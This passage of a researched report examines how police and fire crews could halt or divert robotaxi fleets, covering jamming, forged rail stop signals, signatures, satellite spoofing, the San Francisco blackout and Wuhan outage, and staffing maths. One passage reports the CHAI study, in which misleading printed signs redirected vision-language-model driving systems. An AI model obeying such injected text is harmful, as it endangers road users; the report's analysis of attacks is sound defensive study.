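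The clause also does not mention fully autonomous weapons, which the directive defines as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, 2023). Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive does not require a human in the loop, although officials often say it does. However, the 2012 edition lists "communications degradation" among the causes of failures that could lead to unintended attacks, according to a passage quoted by FAS, an American science policy group.

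The department updated the directive in January 2023 but left its core unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon now referred to an "operator" instead of a "human operator". The Department of Defense excludes unarmed platforms from the 2023 edition's scope, so the directive sets no default for a surveillance drone that loses its link.

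Much depends on whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous. A drone that homes in on a lorry its pilot selected looks semi-autonomous, while one that searches for another lorry after the first drives away looks autonomous. The distinction was still disputed in July 2026, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, described a lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means.

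### Partial remedies

The most obvious remedy is a second link. If two links each lose 1% of messages independently, both will lose the same message once in 10,000 times. The car should accept a stop order from either link, which reduces missed stops, and assume it has lost contact only when both are silent, which reduces false stops. But every extra link gives a forger another way to send fake orders.

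The calculation also assumes that the links fail independently. Two mobile networks may share a mast or a power supply, and a jammer may block both. Links that work on different physical principles are harder to block together. Malik describes a proposal to combine mobile networks, short-range radio and visible light for cars that drive in close formation, on the grounds that any single technology may not be reliable enough. A radio jammer cannot block light, but light needs a clear line of sight. It could carry a stop order from a police car behind a robotaxi, but not from an office across the city.

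A stop button on the machine avoids the problem because it needs no radio signal. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft of the next edition of the machinery standard, says that a wireless emergency stop should not be the only way to stop a machine in an emergency. The draft also adds requirements on cybersecurity and grades of protection against jamming and replay attacks.

Stop buttons work best where people stand near slow or stationary machines. A passenger can press one in a moving car, but a police officer on the pavement can't reach it until the car has stopped. A button on the outside would help fire crews who find a car parked across a hose, but it would also let pranksters stop a car more easily than they can with a traffic cone. Each button would stop only one car.

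The third remedy, making the machine safe without the link, has the best experimental support. Malik and colleagues simulated a platoon, a line of vehicles that drive close together and coordinate their speed by radio. In the basic design, a vehicle that lost contact kept following the last command it had received. If that command was to accelerate, it went on accelerating even when the vehicle ahead braked. This is what happens when designers don't specify what a vehicle should do after losing contact. Under simulated jamming, the basic design crashed in 1,475 of 3,575 runs, or about 41%.

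The researchers then added a fallback. When messages stopped arriving on time, each vehicle switched to ordinary adaptive cruise control, which uses the vehicle's own radar to keep its distance. This prevented collisions whether the jamming blocked some or all of the messages. A different fallback, which kept some cooperation between vehicles and widened the gaps between them, cut collisions by up to 66% under heavier interference. These results came from simulations of jamming's effects on a simplified radio channel, and Malik had not yet checked them against physical jamming. The large difference between the designs is still strong evidence that a vehicle's own sensors can replace a lost link for avoiding a collision with the car in front.

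Literature reviews can give a misleading picture of which countermeasures work, because the number of papers that discuss a remedy doesn't measure its effectiveness. Stuttard and colleagues found 68 mentions of countermeasures in the literature on remotely operated vehicles and treated the most frequent ones as good practice. These included encryption and authentication, neither of which restores a jammed link. The review also recommends minimum risk manoeuvres, in which the vehicle brings itself to a safe stop, and these do help against jamming.

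When the link fails, a very good fallback can keep a car from crashing and find it a sensible place to park. But the car still hasn't received the fire chief's order, so it may park on the street the chief wanted to clear.

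## What happens when a stop signal is forged?

A jammer blocks genuine messages, while a forger may imitate a stop order, falsify the machine's position or map, or alter what its sensors detect. Railways have a long record of forged orders because some of their radio systems obey a command without checking who sent it.

### Poland's emergency brake

In August 1980 a freight train near Otłoczyn in Poland set off without permission towards an oncoming passenger train. The signallers knew the danger but could not stop either train, and 67 people died. *Radio-Stop nie wiadomo skąd* (2023), an article in the Polish railway magazine Z Biegiem Szyn, traces radio-stop, a signal that halts trains from a distance, to this disaster. Polish auditors credited radio-stop with preventing 58 accidents between the start of 2012 and the middle of 2017. Over the same period PKP PLK, the track manager, recorded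 1,873 unauthorised signals, about 32 for every accident prevented.

Late on Friday, August 25, 2023, someone began sending the signal around Szczecin in north-west Poland, while the Russian anthem played over railway radios. More than 20 services ran late, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). On Sunday morning, false signals stopped several trains in the north-east, and police arrested two men in Białystok, including a serving police officer. Nearly 100 trains were stopped or delayed over the weekend, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). The disruption continued after the arrests, and on Tuesday false signals had stopped another 25 trains in four regions by 1 p.m., according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023).

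A deputy interior minister suspected an attempt to destabilise Poland before the October election. Niebezpiecznik, a Polish cybersecurity site, thought pranksters more likely and objected to the word "cyberattack", because the senders had not needed to break into anything. Some earlier culprits were thieves who used the signal to halt freight trains and steal fuel or gravel, according to the rail regulator's report for 2018.

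Most of these signals did little harm. NIK, Poland's supreme audit office, counted 1,971 of them between January 2020 and September 2023, which together caused 4,334 minutes of delay, or a little over two minutes each on average. A fault in the traffic control equipment on March 17, 2022 caused roughly thirty times as much delay, 128,579 minutes, in about a day. The counts are uncertain, since the rail regulator recorded 557 unauthorised signals in 2021 and NIK only 440.

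Officials disagreed about the danger. PKP PLK's president said that false signals never affect rail safety (Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK*). Poland's internal security agency said that a 57-year-old man who had been stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław since March 2024 had risked a large-scale disaster. The agency needed several months and the help of other services to catch him (ABW's *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*). The low average delay is a poor measure of the danger in a case like this, because the sender chose where the trains would stop.

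PKP PLK's president blamed the lack of authentication on the age of the analogue equipment. The system's purpose probably mattered too. After Otłoczyn, the railway wanted a signal that would stop any train at once, and a check on the sender would have added another way for a genuine warning to fail.

In August 2023 the president estimated that replacing the analogue radios would cost about 200 million zloty, with train operators paying much of it, and promised to speed up the work. A separate digital radio system, GSM-R, went into full service on its first lines in December 2025. PKP PLK's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026) announced that more lines would follow in March 2026, bringing the total to about 1,500 km, and said the system greatly reduces the risk of unauthorised alarms. The whole network has roughly 19,000 km of line. According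 to Developing Telecoms, tests on the Central Railway Line, one of the country's most important routes, were not due to start until August 2026.

### The last wagon of an American freight train

American freight trains carry a device on the last wagon that measures pressure in the brake line and radios it to the locomotive (Trains' *Cybersecurity agency issues warning about end-of-train device vulnerability*). The device can also receive commands to apply the brakes. On July 10, 2025, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned that an attacker could forge these commands. Siemens, which makes some of the affected equipment, describes the flaw as "weak authentication". The radio link can detect messages garbled by interference, but it cannot verify who sent them.

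A false command could stop a train suddenly or "induce brake failure", according to the warning as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. Brake failure is worse, because a genuine stop command would then have no effect. The flaw's published score of 8.1 out of 10 assumes an attacker close enough to reach the radio link, which rules out an attack over the internet. CISA knew of no attempts to exploit the flaw.

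The industry had years of notice. Neil Smith, one of two researchers whom CISA credits with reporting the flaw, says he found it in 2012 and later learned that someone else had identified it by 2005. In 2016 a security official at the Association of American Railroads, which sets the industry's standards, questioned the need to act because nobody had seen a "cyber-driven derailment" outside a test. Reuters made the problem public in 2018, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank.

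The association chose a new protocol in May 2025, but Smith does not expect the new systems before 2027. He thinks full replacement could take more than five years and cost more than $7 billion. By that estimate, the replacement would finish at least 25 years after the flaw was first reported.

Replacing equipment gradually also delays the benefit. Until every train has the new device, even upgraded trains may have to keep accepting the old signals, which a forger can still send. A robotaxi company has an easier task because it can update the software in all its cars within weeks.

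### Proving who sent an order

Someone could forge a message at either of the radio or network steps in the fire chief's halt channel, posing as the chief to the robotaxi company or as the company to its cars. A forged order to halt would cause a false stop, while a forged cancellation would release cars that the chief wanted to hold. A false reply that a car had already left the street would also undermine the halt, because the chief would stop looking for that car.

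A digital signature makes all of these harder to forge. The sender holds a private key, which is a secret number, and each car holds the matching public key. To sign an order, the sender's computer reduces the text to a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one digit of the address, then combines the fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature. The car computes the fingerprint of the text it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.

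Both ends compute the authentication tag from a shared secret, so if every car in a fleet holds the same secret, a thief who extracts it from one car can forge orders to all of them. Signatures avoid this because a stolen car yields only the public key for orders, which can check them but not create them. Replies need the same protection, so each car must have its own private key to sign them.

A signature alone does not stop a replay attack, because a copied order still carries a valid signature. Engineers use two main methods to prevent replay attacks.

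The first is a counter. The sender numbers each order and signs the number along with the text. A car that has accepted order 41 rejects any order numbered 41 or lower. This works even if messages travel only one way, but both the car and the sender must keep track of the count. If a repair wipes the car's memory, it may accept old orders again, and if the sender's computer restarts from 1, the car will reject genuine ones. A counter also cannot reveal a delay, because an order that first reaches the car an hour late still carries an unused number.

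In the other method, the car sends a fresh random number and accepts only an order whose signature covers that number. A number with 64 binary digits has about 18 billion billion possible values, so an order recorded last week has practically no chance of matching. A match also shows that the sender signed the order after receiving the number. But the exchange takes an extra message in each direction, and interference with either one blocks the order. For a message that must get through a crowded network during a fire, a counter with an expiry time may be the better choice, though the car then needs a clock that nobody can falsify.

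A valid signature doesn't make an order correct. If someone mistypes the address before signing, the signature will still be valid and the cars will clear the wrong street. A signature also proves only that someone used the key, and that person may have stolen it or broken into the computer that holds it. *Safeguarding Connected Autonomous Vehicle Communication* (Aledhari, Razzak and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry report that lists servers among the most common routes for attacks on connected vehicles. A company can keep the private key in hardware that signs messages without revealing it, but an intruder who controls the server may still be able to request signatures.

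The rightful owner of a key can also misuse it. Zubrzycka-Wasil reports in *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* that investigators hired by a maintenance company found signs that a manufacturer had programmed its trains to break down after rivals serviced them.

### Warnings from passing vehicles

A robotaxi can store its own company's public key in advance. It cannot do the same for every ambulance, roadside beacon and private car that might radio a warning to it. Vehicle radio systems deal with this through certificates. An authority that all the vehicles trust signs a short statement linking a public key to what its holder may do, such as send warnings as an ambulance. The ambulance attaches this certificate to each warning. The receiving car then checks:

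- the authority's signature on the certificate
- the certificate's expiry date and whether the authority has withdrawn it
- the ambulance's signature on the warning
- whether the certificate permits that kind of warning.

If a vehicle always used the same certificate, anyone with a few receivers could follow it around a city. To protect privacy, systems for private cars give each one a supply of short-lived certificates that do not name the owner. But a vehicle that holds several valid certificates at once might pose as several vehicles, which security engineers call a Sybil attack. For example, it could make a clear road look blocked by posing as a queue of cars.

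Certificates also don't protect against a certified vehicle that an attacker has taken over. *Security of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Chowdhury, Islam and Khan, 2019) describes how such a vehicle could broadcast false messages, or hide a real reason to stop by failing to pass on other vehicles' collision warnings. The authority can withdraw the vehicle's certificate, but only after someone notices the takeover, and the withdrawal notice must then reach every other car. A car that has been out of contact may keep accepting the certificate until it expires.

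Researchers have tried to use behaviour to detect senders that have valid certificates but send false information. In one method that Chowdhury and colleagues describe, a car scores each sender on criteria such as transmission range, speed and direction, then adds up the weighted scores. For example, the weights might be 0.2 for range, 0.4 for speed and 0.4 for direction, and the car might trust any sender that scores at least 0.7. A sender with a believable speed and direction would then score 0.8 even if it claimed to be too far away for its signal to reach the car. Because good scores on two criteria can outweigh an impossible claim on the third, a careful designer would reject impossible claims before adding up the scores.

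### False positions and false maps

A car obeys a geofencing directive by comparing the closed area's coordinates with its own position, so someone who falsifies that position can defeat a genuine order. If the car is inside the closed area but calculates that it is outside, it keeps driving. The opposite error makes it stop or turn away on an open street.

An attacker who tampers with the map can also keep cars off an open road by adding a false closure, or send them into a closed one by deleting a real closure. Companies can sign map updates the same way they can sign orders. Chowdhury and colleagues recommend message authentication for software updates, since a false update could give an attacker control of the car. A signed map may still be wrong if the company accepted a false closure report before signing.

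Satellite positioning is harder to protect. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites, and civilian signals traditionally carried no proof of their origin. Spoofing can falsify the receiver's position, speed and time. If the car sets its clock by the satellites, a false time can also make an expired order look current or a current one look expired.

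Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has offered a free authentication service since July 2025. Its satellites broadcast their navigation data with short tags computed from a key that Galileo has not yet released. The receiver stores both. About half a minute later, the satellites broadcast the key, and the receiver uses it to recompute the tags and check them against the stored ones. A forger can also read the key then, but can't use it to forge new messages because the receiver checks those with the next key.

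The receiver must also check that the key came from Galileo. The keys form a chain, and applying a one-way calculation to each new key gives the one before it. The receiver repeats the calculation until it reaches a starting key that Galileo has signed. Nobody can reverse the calculation, so knowing the keys already released does not help anyone predict later ones.

The wait matters because a car going 15 metres per second travels 450 metres in half a minute. A more basic problem is that the tags authenticate the data in the signal but not its arrival time, which the receiver uses to measure distance. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so delaying a genuine signal by even that much can cause a large position error while the tags still match. The service also covers only Galileo's data, so a receiver that combines Galileo with the American GPS needs a rule for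 how far to trust the GPS data.

Other instruments in the car can expose many of these errors. Wheel sensors and an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation, estimate how far the car has moved since its last known position. If the satellite position jumps two streets while the wheels have turned only a few times, the car can reject it. A gradual error is harder to detect because the wheel and inertial estimates also drift. Comparing lidar readings with a stored map limits that drift, which is one reason a robotaxi may be harder to mislead than a phone. The comparison works less well where the surroundings have few distinctive features or have changed since the company mapped them.

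### Cones, signs and what the sensors see

The San Francisco cone protests began in July 2023, when a group called Safe Street Rebel opposed letting Cruise and Waymo expand their paid services in the city, ahead of a state vote due that August. A car with a cone on its hood generally stayed where it was until someone removed the cone or the company intervened. Waymo called the protests vandalism. Goodall cites one of these stoppages to support closing roads with cones, although anyone can place one.

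Altering a traffic sign can keep an automated car from stopping when it should. Chowdhury and colleagues describe research in which a few stickers or a little graffiti caused sign-recognition software to misclassify a traffic sign. A person might see nothing wrong, but a car that mistakes a stop sign for another kind may drive through the junction without stopping.

Newer driving systems may also read the words on a sign. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested misleading signs on vehicles controlled by large vision-language models, which interpret pictures and text together. The signs succeeded in 81.8% of the tests on a driving model and in more than 87% of those with a small robotic car. Text from an impostor can similarly redirect an AI agent. *CHAI* did not test a commercial robotaxi, which has other sensors and a detailed map and may not give a language model the final decision.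 The results are therefore better evidence about a design that some developers may adopt than about the cars now on the road.

Cross-checks between sensors help against some of these tricks. If a camera detects a barrier painted on a sheet, lidar can measure that the surface is flat. If laser interference creates a false object in the lidar data, the camera may show an empty road. A disagreement between two sensors can reveal an error but not which sensor is wrong, so designers may add radar as a third. They must still choose what the car does when the sensors disagree. If it brakes every time, an attacker can force a stop by deceiving just one sensor. If it ignores a lone reading, it could hit something that only one sensor detected. A stored map can settle some cases, such as a permanent stop sign that the camera has misread.

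Comparing sensors can't expose a false cone, because the cone is real and the camera, lidar and radar all detect it correctly. None of them can measure whether the person who put it there had the right to close the road. A cone also can't carry a digital signature, as a message can. A city could publish a signed list of road closures and have cars ignore any cone not on it, but the cars would then drive past a cone that a firefighter had just put down in front of a burning building and had not yet added to the list. If the cars instead obey every cone and ask remote staff what to do, a prankster can still stop them until the staff answer, and the cars need a working radio link to ask.

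## What happened when whole robotaxi fleets stopped?

Two accidental stoppages come closest to testing a lockdown. In San Francisco in December 2025, a power cut left Waymo's cars waiting at dark traffic lights for answers from remote staff, who could not keep up. In Wuhan, in central China, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis halted one evening in March 2026, some of them in the middle of fast roads. Neither was a full test, because human drivers were still moving around the stopped cars. There was also one deliberate halt in San Francisco, when Waymo suspended its service and told its cars to park.

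### San Francisco, December 20, 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune. Some traffic lights were dark by noon. In a filing to the state's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks remote assistance to confirm that it can go, and waits at the junction for an answer. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, Waymo explained that it had set up these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. The checks had worked in smaller outages. By Waymo's count, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

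The fleet had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo started recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the cars began sending far more requests than usual, and the answers slowed down. Cars waiting for a reply stood still at intersections and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back to its depots.

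Over those eleven hours the fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, just under two for each car in the area. The county transportation authority wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled (SFCTA, 2026), but that is the number of stops, not cars. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, while people had to retrieve a car at least 63 times. Waymo points out that some stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge, so the total overstates the trouble at dark signals. The total also doesn't distinguish a two-minute stop from a forty-minute one, and at a city hearing in March 2026 Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

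*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car. Stationary Waymos blocked public transport in seven cases, and one transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. The agency thinks these numbers are too low because its staff were busy with the emergency and did not stop to write reports.

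Three of the incidents held up the fire department. When the first crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., a Waymo was blocking traffic, and firefighters had to move it to let other units in. Later that afternoon, another Waymo stopped an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.

In the third incident, the city sent the robotaxi companies electronic messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. telling them to avoid the area around a fire near Grant Avenue. A Waymo still blocked Grant Avenue completely and held up a unit on its way to the fire. At 5:53, 21 minutes after the first message, a dispatcher was on hold with Waymo trying to get the car removed. The firefighters in the street could not tell whether the instruction had never reached the car or had reached it when it could not move.

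The dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. At the hearing, Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge in remote-assistance requests from its cars that had delayed the cars themselves. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road immediately. Dispatchers had also struggled to get help from the hotline during another emergency on June 8, 2025, when they spent 38 minutes on five calls without an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after the mayor sent a text.

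### How well did the deliberate halt work?

Waymo's suspension of its service is the best evidence so far of how quickly a willing company can clear its cars from a city in trouble. The city received the most reports of stopped cars between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, and dispatchers were still calling the hotline until about 8 p.m. Some of those reports may describe cars that had stopped earlier, since people take time to call. Even so, the streets were not clear two hours after the company gave the order.

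Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars began having problems. An earlier suspension would have prevented new trips, but cars already in the blackout would still have had to cross dark junctions to reach a kerb or depot, and some would have sent confirmation requests on the way.

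Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer questions. At the hearing it apologised and described extra training for its hotline staff and a triage system for problems. The technical changes mostly prepare the fleet for another power cut. If an earthquake left rubble in the streets, the cars would send different questions, and marking a blackout would not resolve them. With fewer confirmation checks, the cars also handle more crossings with dark signals on their own, although Waymo introduced the checks for safety.

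### Did the cars lose their connection?

Before Waymo published its explanation, several experts told reporters they suspected a loss of mobile phone service. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, offered three guesses, labelled as speculation. The power cut might have taken down the wireless networks. The remote staff might have been able to reach the cars but unable to suggest anything the cars' software would accept. Or the company might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when there were too many.

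Waymo's account of a backlog is closest to the last of these. The second is at least possible, because remote staff only give advice, which the driving system can use or reject (Waymo, *Advice, not control*, 2026). Waymo has a reputation to protect, but its backlog explanation fits the record. If answers arrived late, most cars would eventually drive on by themselves, and more than 96% of the stops ended that way. A temporary network outage could produce the same pattern, so some cars may also have lost contact.

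If the network was working, the delay came from waiting for a person to become free. A message between a car and an American assistance centre typically takes only about 150 milliseconds each way, or about 250 milliseconds if the centre is abroad.

### Wuhan, March 31, 2026

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that driverless taxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Police put the number at more than 100, blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to AP (2026).

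One passenger's car stopped after turning a corner, and its screen showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed the SOS button, heard that help was on its way, and got out. Other passengers were afraid to get out because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road without traffic lights, with vehicles passing on both sides.

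Wang (2026) interviewed a passenger, Lu Guanggu, for *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Lu's 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. Customer service did not answer his calls, and the app still showed the trip as active. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car mentioned a "network issue". Lu could open the doors, but he stayed inside because of the traffic. Videos online showed other drivers running into the back of stopped robotaxis.

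The police finding was preliminary, and nobody appears to have published a fuller one. On April 2 a city transport official promised that the investigation's results would be made public. As of early September, Baidu had not disclosed the cause, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

The popular explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's computers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that this was more likely than a failure of the driving software, because so many cars had stopped at the same time. A July commentary, ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), presented the lost connection as fact but named no source. The recorded messages that passengers received about the network also support this explanation, but they are not findings from an investigation.

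If Zhu is right, Baidu's cars stopped because they lost contact with the company, and a fault there stopped cars across a whole city, while a jammer at the kerb could stop only those within its range. But Lu's car pulled off the main carriageway after the in-car SOS system responded. By then the car could move and somebody or something at the company could reach it, so at least that car had not lost contact for good.

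### What China did next

The Wuhan outage led China to stop issuing new licences for level 4 vehicles in April, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg story that relied on unnamed sources. Without new licences, companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to other cities. Three government agencies called in officials from the cities that had robotaxis or trials and told local governments to review their safety monitoring. Existing services in other cities kept running, but Baidu's in Wuhan stayed shut.

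An industry-wide review ended in late June, and some cities then gradually began issuing permits again, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), which cited unnamed people. In August, people in Wuhan could order driverless taxis again, but only in outlying districts. FintecDaily reported that users in one district completed trips normally, while those in another waited a long time without getting a car.

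New national rules address the suspected cause, which may not be the real one. According to ifeng, a draft mandatory standard completed in June requires a driving system to manage by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. CNA's *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that China's safety rules, which take effect on July 1, 2027, also include a mandatory deactivation override. The two requirements may conflict, because a car that copes well without its communication link may also keep driving when a jammer blocks an order to stop.

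### How many staff does a fleet need?

Remote assistance works like a call centre that takes requests from cars. Call centres often use a formula called Erlang C to decide how many people to put on a shift, and Goodall applies it to remote driving.

The formula starts with the load, which is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the time each one takes in hours. Sixty requests an hour at five minutes each make a load of 60 × 5/60 = 5, so on average five people are busy. But five staff would not be enough, because requests arrive at random. When several come at once, a queue forms, and staff cannot use their earlier idle time to clear it.

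Let A be the load and N the number of staff. The chance P that a new request has to wait is:

P = B ÷ (F + B)

F = 1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)!

B = (Aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − A)

Here 3! means 3 × 2 × 1, and so on. F is the sum of the relative likelihoods of every situation where at least one person is free. B is the same sum for the situations where everyone is busy, however long the queue. P is therefore the proportion of time that everyone is busy.

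With a load of 5 and eight staff, F is about 128.6. B is 5⁸/8!, or 9.69, times 8/3, which gives 25.8. So P is 25.8 ÷ 154.4, or about 17%. The cars that have to wait will be delayed by 100 seconds on average, which most other drivers would tolerate.

Now suppose a blackout multiplies the requests by ten, which raises the load to 50. Each person can handle 12 requests an hour, so eight people can handle 96, but 600 are arriving. The formula no longer applies because N − A is negative, and the queue grows without limit, by 504 cars an hour.

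| Requests per hour | Load | Staff | Chance of waiting | Average wait, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 6 | 59% | 2.9 minutes |
| 60 | 5 | 8 | 17% | 17 seconds |
| 60 | 5 | 10 | 4% | 2 seconds |
| 600 | 50 | 8 | practically certain | keeps growing |
| 600 | 50 | 59 | 15% | 5 seconds |

In a real fleet, the queue of requests can't grow forever, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send a second request. But the queue stops growing only when nearly every car in the area is standing still.

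The queue would also outlast the surge. If requests fell back to 60 an hour after one hour, the eight staff could handle only 36 waiting requests an hour on top of the new ones, so they would need 14 hours to clear the 504 cars left over. Each minute of delay at the start of a surge like this one would add about 14 minutes to the time needed to clear the queue, which supports Koopman's view that Waymo should have acted sooner.

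A company can't find 51 trained people in a few minutes, so answering each request faster may be easier than adding staff. If staff could confirm a dark signal in 30 seconds instead of five minutes, 600 requests an hour would make a load of only 5, and eight people could cope again. Waymo's blackout marker also lowers the load, by reducing the number of requests.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote-assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If all 829 cars in the San Francisco blackout had asked for help at once and all 70 staff had dealt with nothing else, the last car would have got its reply after about an hour at five minutes per answer, or after six minutes at 30 seconds per answer. Outsiders can't easily tell which figure is more realistic. At the March hearing, Waymo would not give the city its ratio of remote operators to cars.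 Senator Markey's office (2026), which questioned the whole industry, found large differences between companies in response times and operators' qualifications.

A remote workforce sized for ordinary driving would be far too small for a lockdown. Goodall estimates that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle drove itself, each needed help once in 397 hours of driving, and each request took five minutes. But 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston alone at any moment. If they all needed a remote driver at once, the entire national workforce could serve about one in eight, and fewer in practice because many operators would be off shift.

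The 397-hour figure comes from Waymo's 2018 tests in California and measures how often its automated driving disengaged, which is only a rough guide to how often a car requests advice today. The comparison also assumes that every car needs its own operator at the same moment. That is reasonable if passengers are trying to get out of a lockdown by having someone drive them remotely, but too pessimistic if each car needs only a few seconds of advice, as many did in San Francisco. A better estimate of the request rate would change the 19,072 figure, but Erlang C would still assume that cars request help independently, when in a blackout or a lockdown they all request it at the same time for the same reason.

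### Where the cars stop, and in what order

The Wuhan cars simply stopped where they were, and drivers ran into some of them. Zhu argued that the cars should have pulled over. Smith, a legal scholar, has spent four years arguing for a stricter definition of the minimal risk condition. He thinks a car that simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs at level 3, which still requires a person ready to take over.

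Finding a better place to stop is harder for a fleet than for one car. At about six metres of kerb each, the 829 cars in the San Francisco blackout would have needed about five kilometres of free parking, in a city where parked cars already fill much of the kerb. Anyone planning a lockdown would need to choose stopping places beforehand and keep them away from fire stations, hospital entrances and evacuation routes. In its filing, the city asked regulators to make companies prepare emergency plans scaled to the size of their fleets and test them in joint exercises.

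The order in which the cars move also matters. Smith noticed in pictures from the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, and one resident told Fortune that five had crowded the intersection outside his apartment. If five cars stand nose to tail, answering the request from the car at the back first doesn't help, because that car can't move until the others have left. A queue that serves requests in order of arrival doesn't account for this, and neither does software that treats each car as if it were alone on the street. A company would do better to first help the car at the front, or the one in the way of an ambulance. Waymo's triage system may do some of this, but the company has not published how it works. On the night of the blackout, Waymo did bring its cars back to the depots in waves, which kept them from all driving into the same jam.

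After a halt, someone also has to get the fleet going again. Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out, but tow-truck operators told reporters that they had spent hours removing its cars. Depots without power can't charge the cars that return to them. When a city-wide lockdown ended, everyone would want to leave at once. If only one in a hundred of Boston's 147,000 vehicles needed five minutes of help to set off, there would be 1,470 requests. Waymo's 70 staff would take an hour and three-quarters to answer them, and some of the cars still waiting would block others that were ready to go.

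## Can police and fire crews halt or divert robotaxis today?

Since July 1, 2026, California emergency officials have been able to require a robotaxi company to direct its whole fleet away from an area. No state law required companies to comply in December 2025, when San Francisco told them to keep their cars away from a fire near Grant Avenue. Stopping cars where they are is harder, because an official has to use the company's phone line, a voice link on each car or, where a car has one, a manual override.

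Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024) reproduces the statute that created these duties. On April 28, 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that put the duties into practice and gave the department new powers.

| Tool | Who can use it | Time limit | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geofencing directive | Emergency officials | Two minutes | Direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area |
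| Emergency phone line | Emergency officials | 30 seconds to answer | Immobilise a car, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs |
| Voice link on the car | Emergency officials near the car | 30 seconds to reach a person | The same |
| Manual override, if the car has one | Police and firefighters | None | Give them access and training |
| Permit restriction | DMV | Immediate for an "imminent hazard" | Obey limits on roads, areas, hours or fleet size |

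### Sending a geofencing directive

The statute defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected occurrence that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. A manhunt or a burst gas main would qualify, but a planned parade probably would not. The official has to identify the place and set an initial duration, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency.

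The statute doesn't limit the size of the area, so an official could in principle name a whole district or even a city. But the directive orders cars to leave or avoid an area. That suits a fire or an evacuation better than a lockdown, which is meant to keep vehicles off the roads. Robotaxis leaving a city at once would add to the traffic on the roads out.

An official may send the message by any "commonly available communication methods". Neither the statute nor the DMV's geofencing provisions specify how a company should check that a message is genuine. Before an official starts sending directives, the company must supply all the information needed to do so. It could issue passwords or digital signature keys at that stage, but the rules do not require it to.

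California's DMV requires each manufacturer to certify that its vehicles meet current industry standards for defending against cyber-attacks and "false vehicle control commands". This helps if someone forges a command to a car, but less if someone poses as a fire chief and writes to the company, because the company would then send its cars a technically genuine command.

The deadline also leaves little time to check whether a message is genuine. The two minutes start when the company receives the message, and the statute makes no exception for one that looks doubtful. A company might reasonably obey first and phone the fire department afterwards, since keeping robotaxis off one street by mistake does little harm, but that would be a worse policy for a message covering half the city.

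### If the company or the car is out of contact

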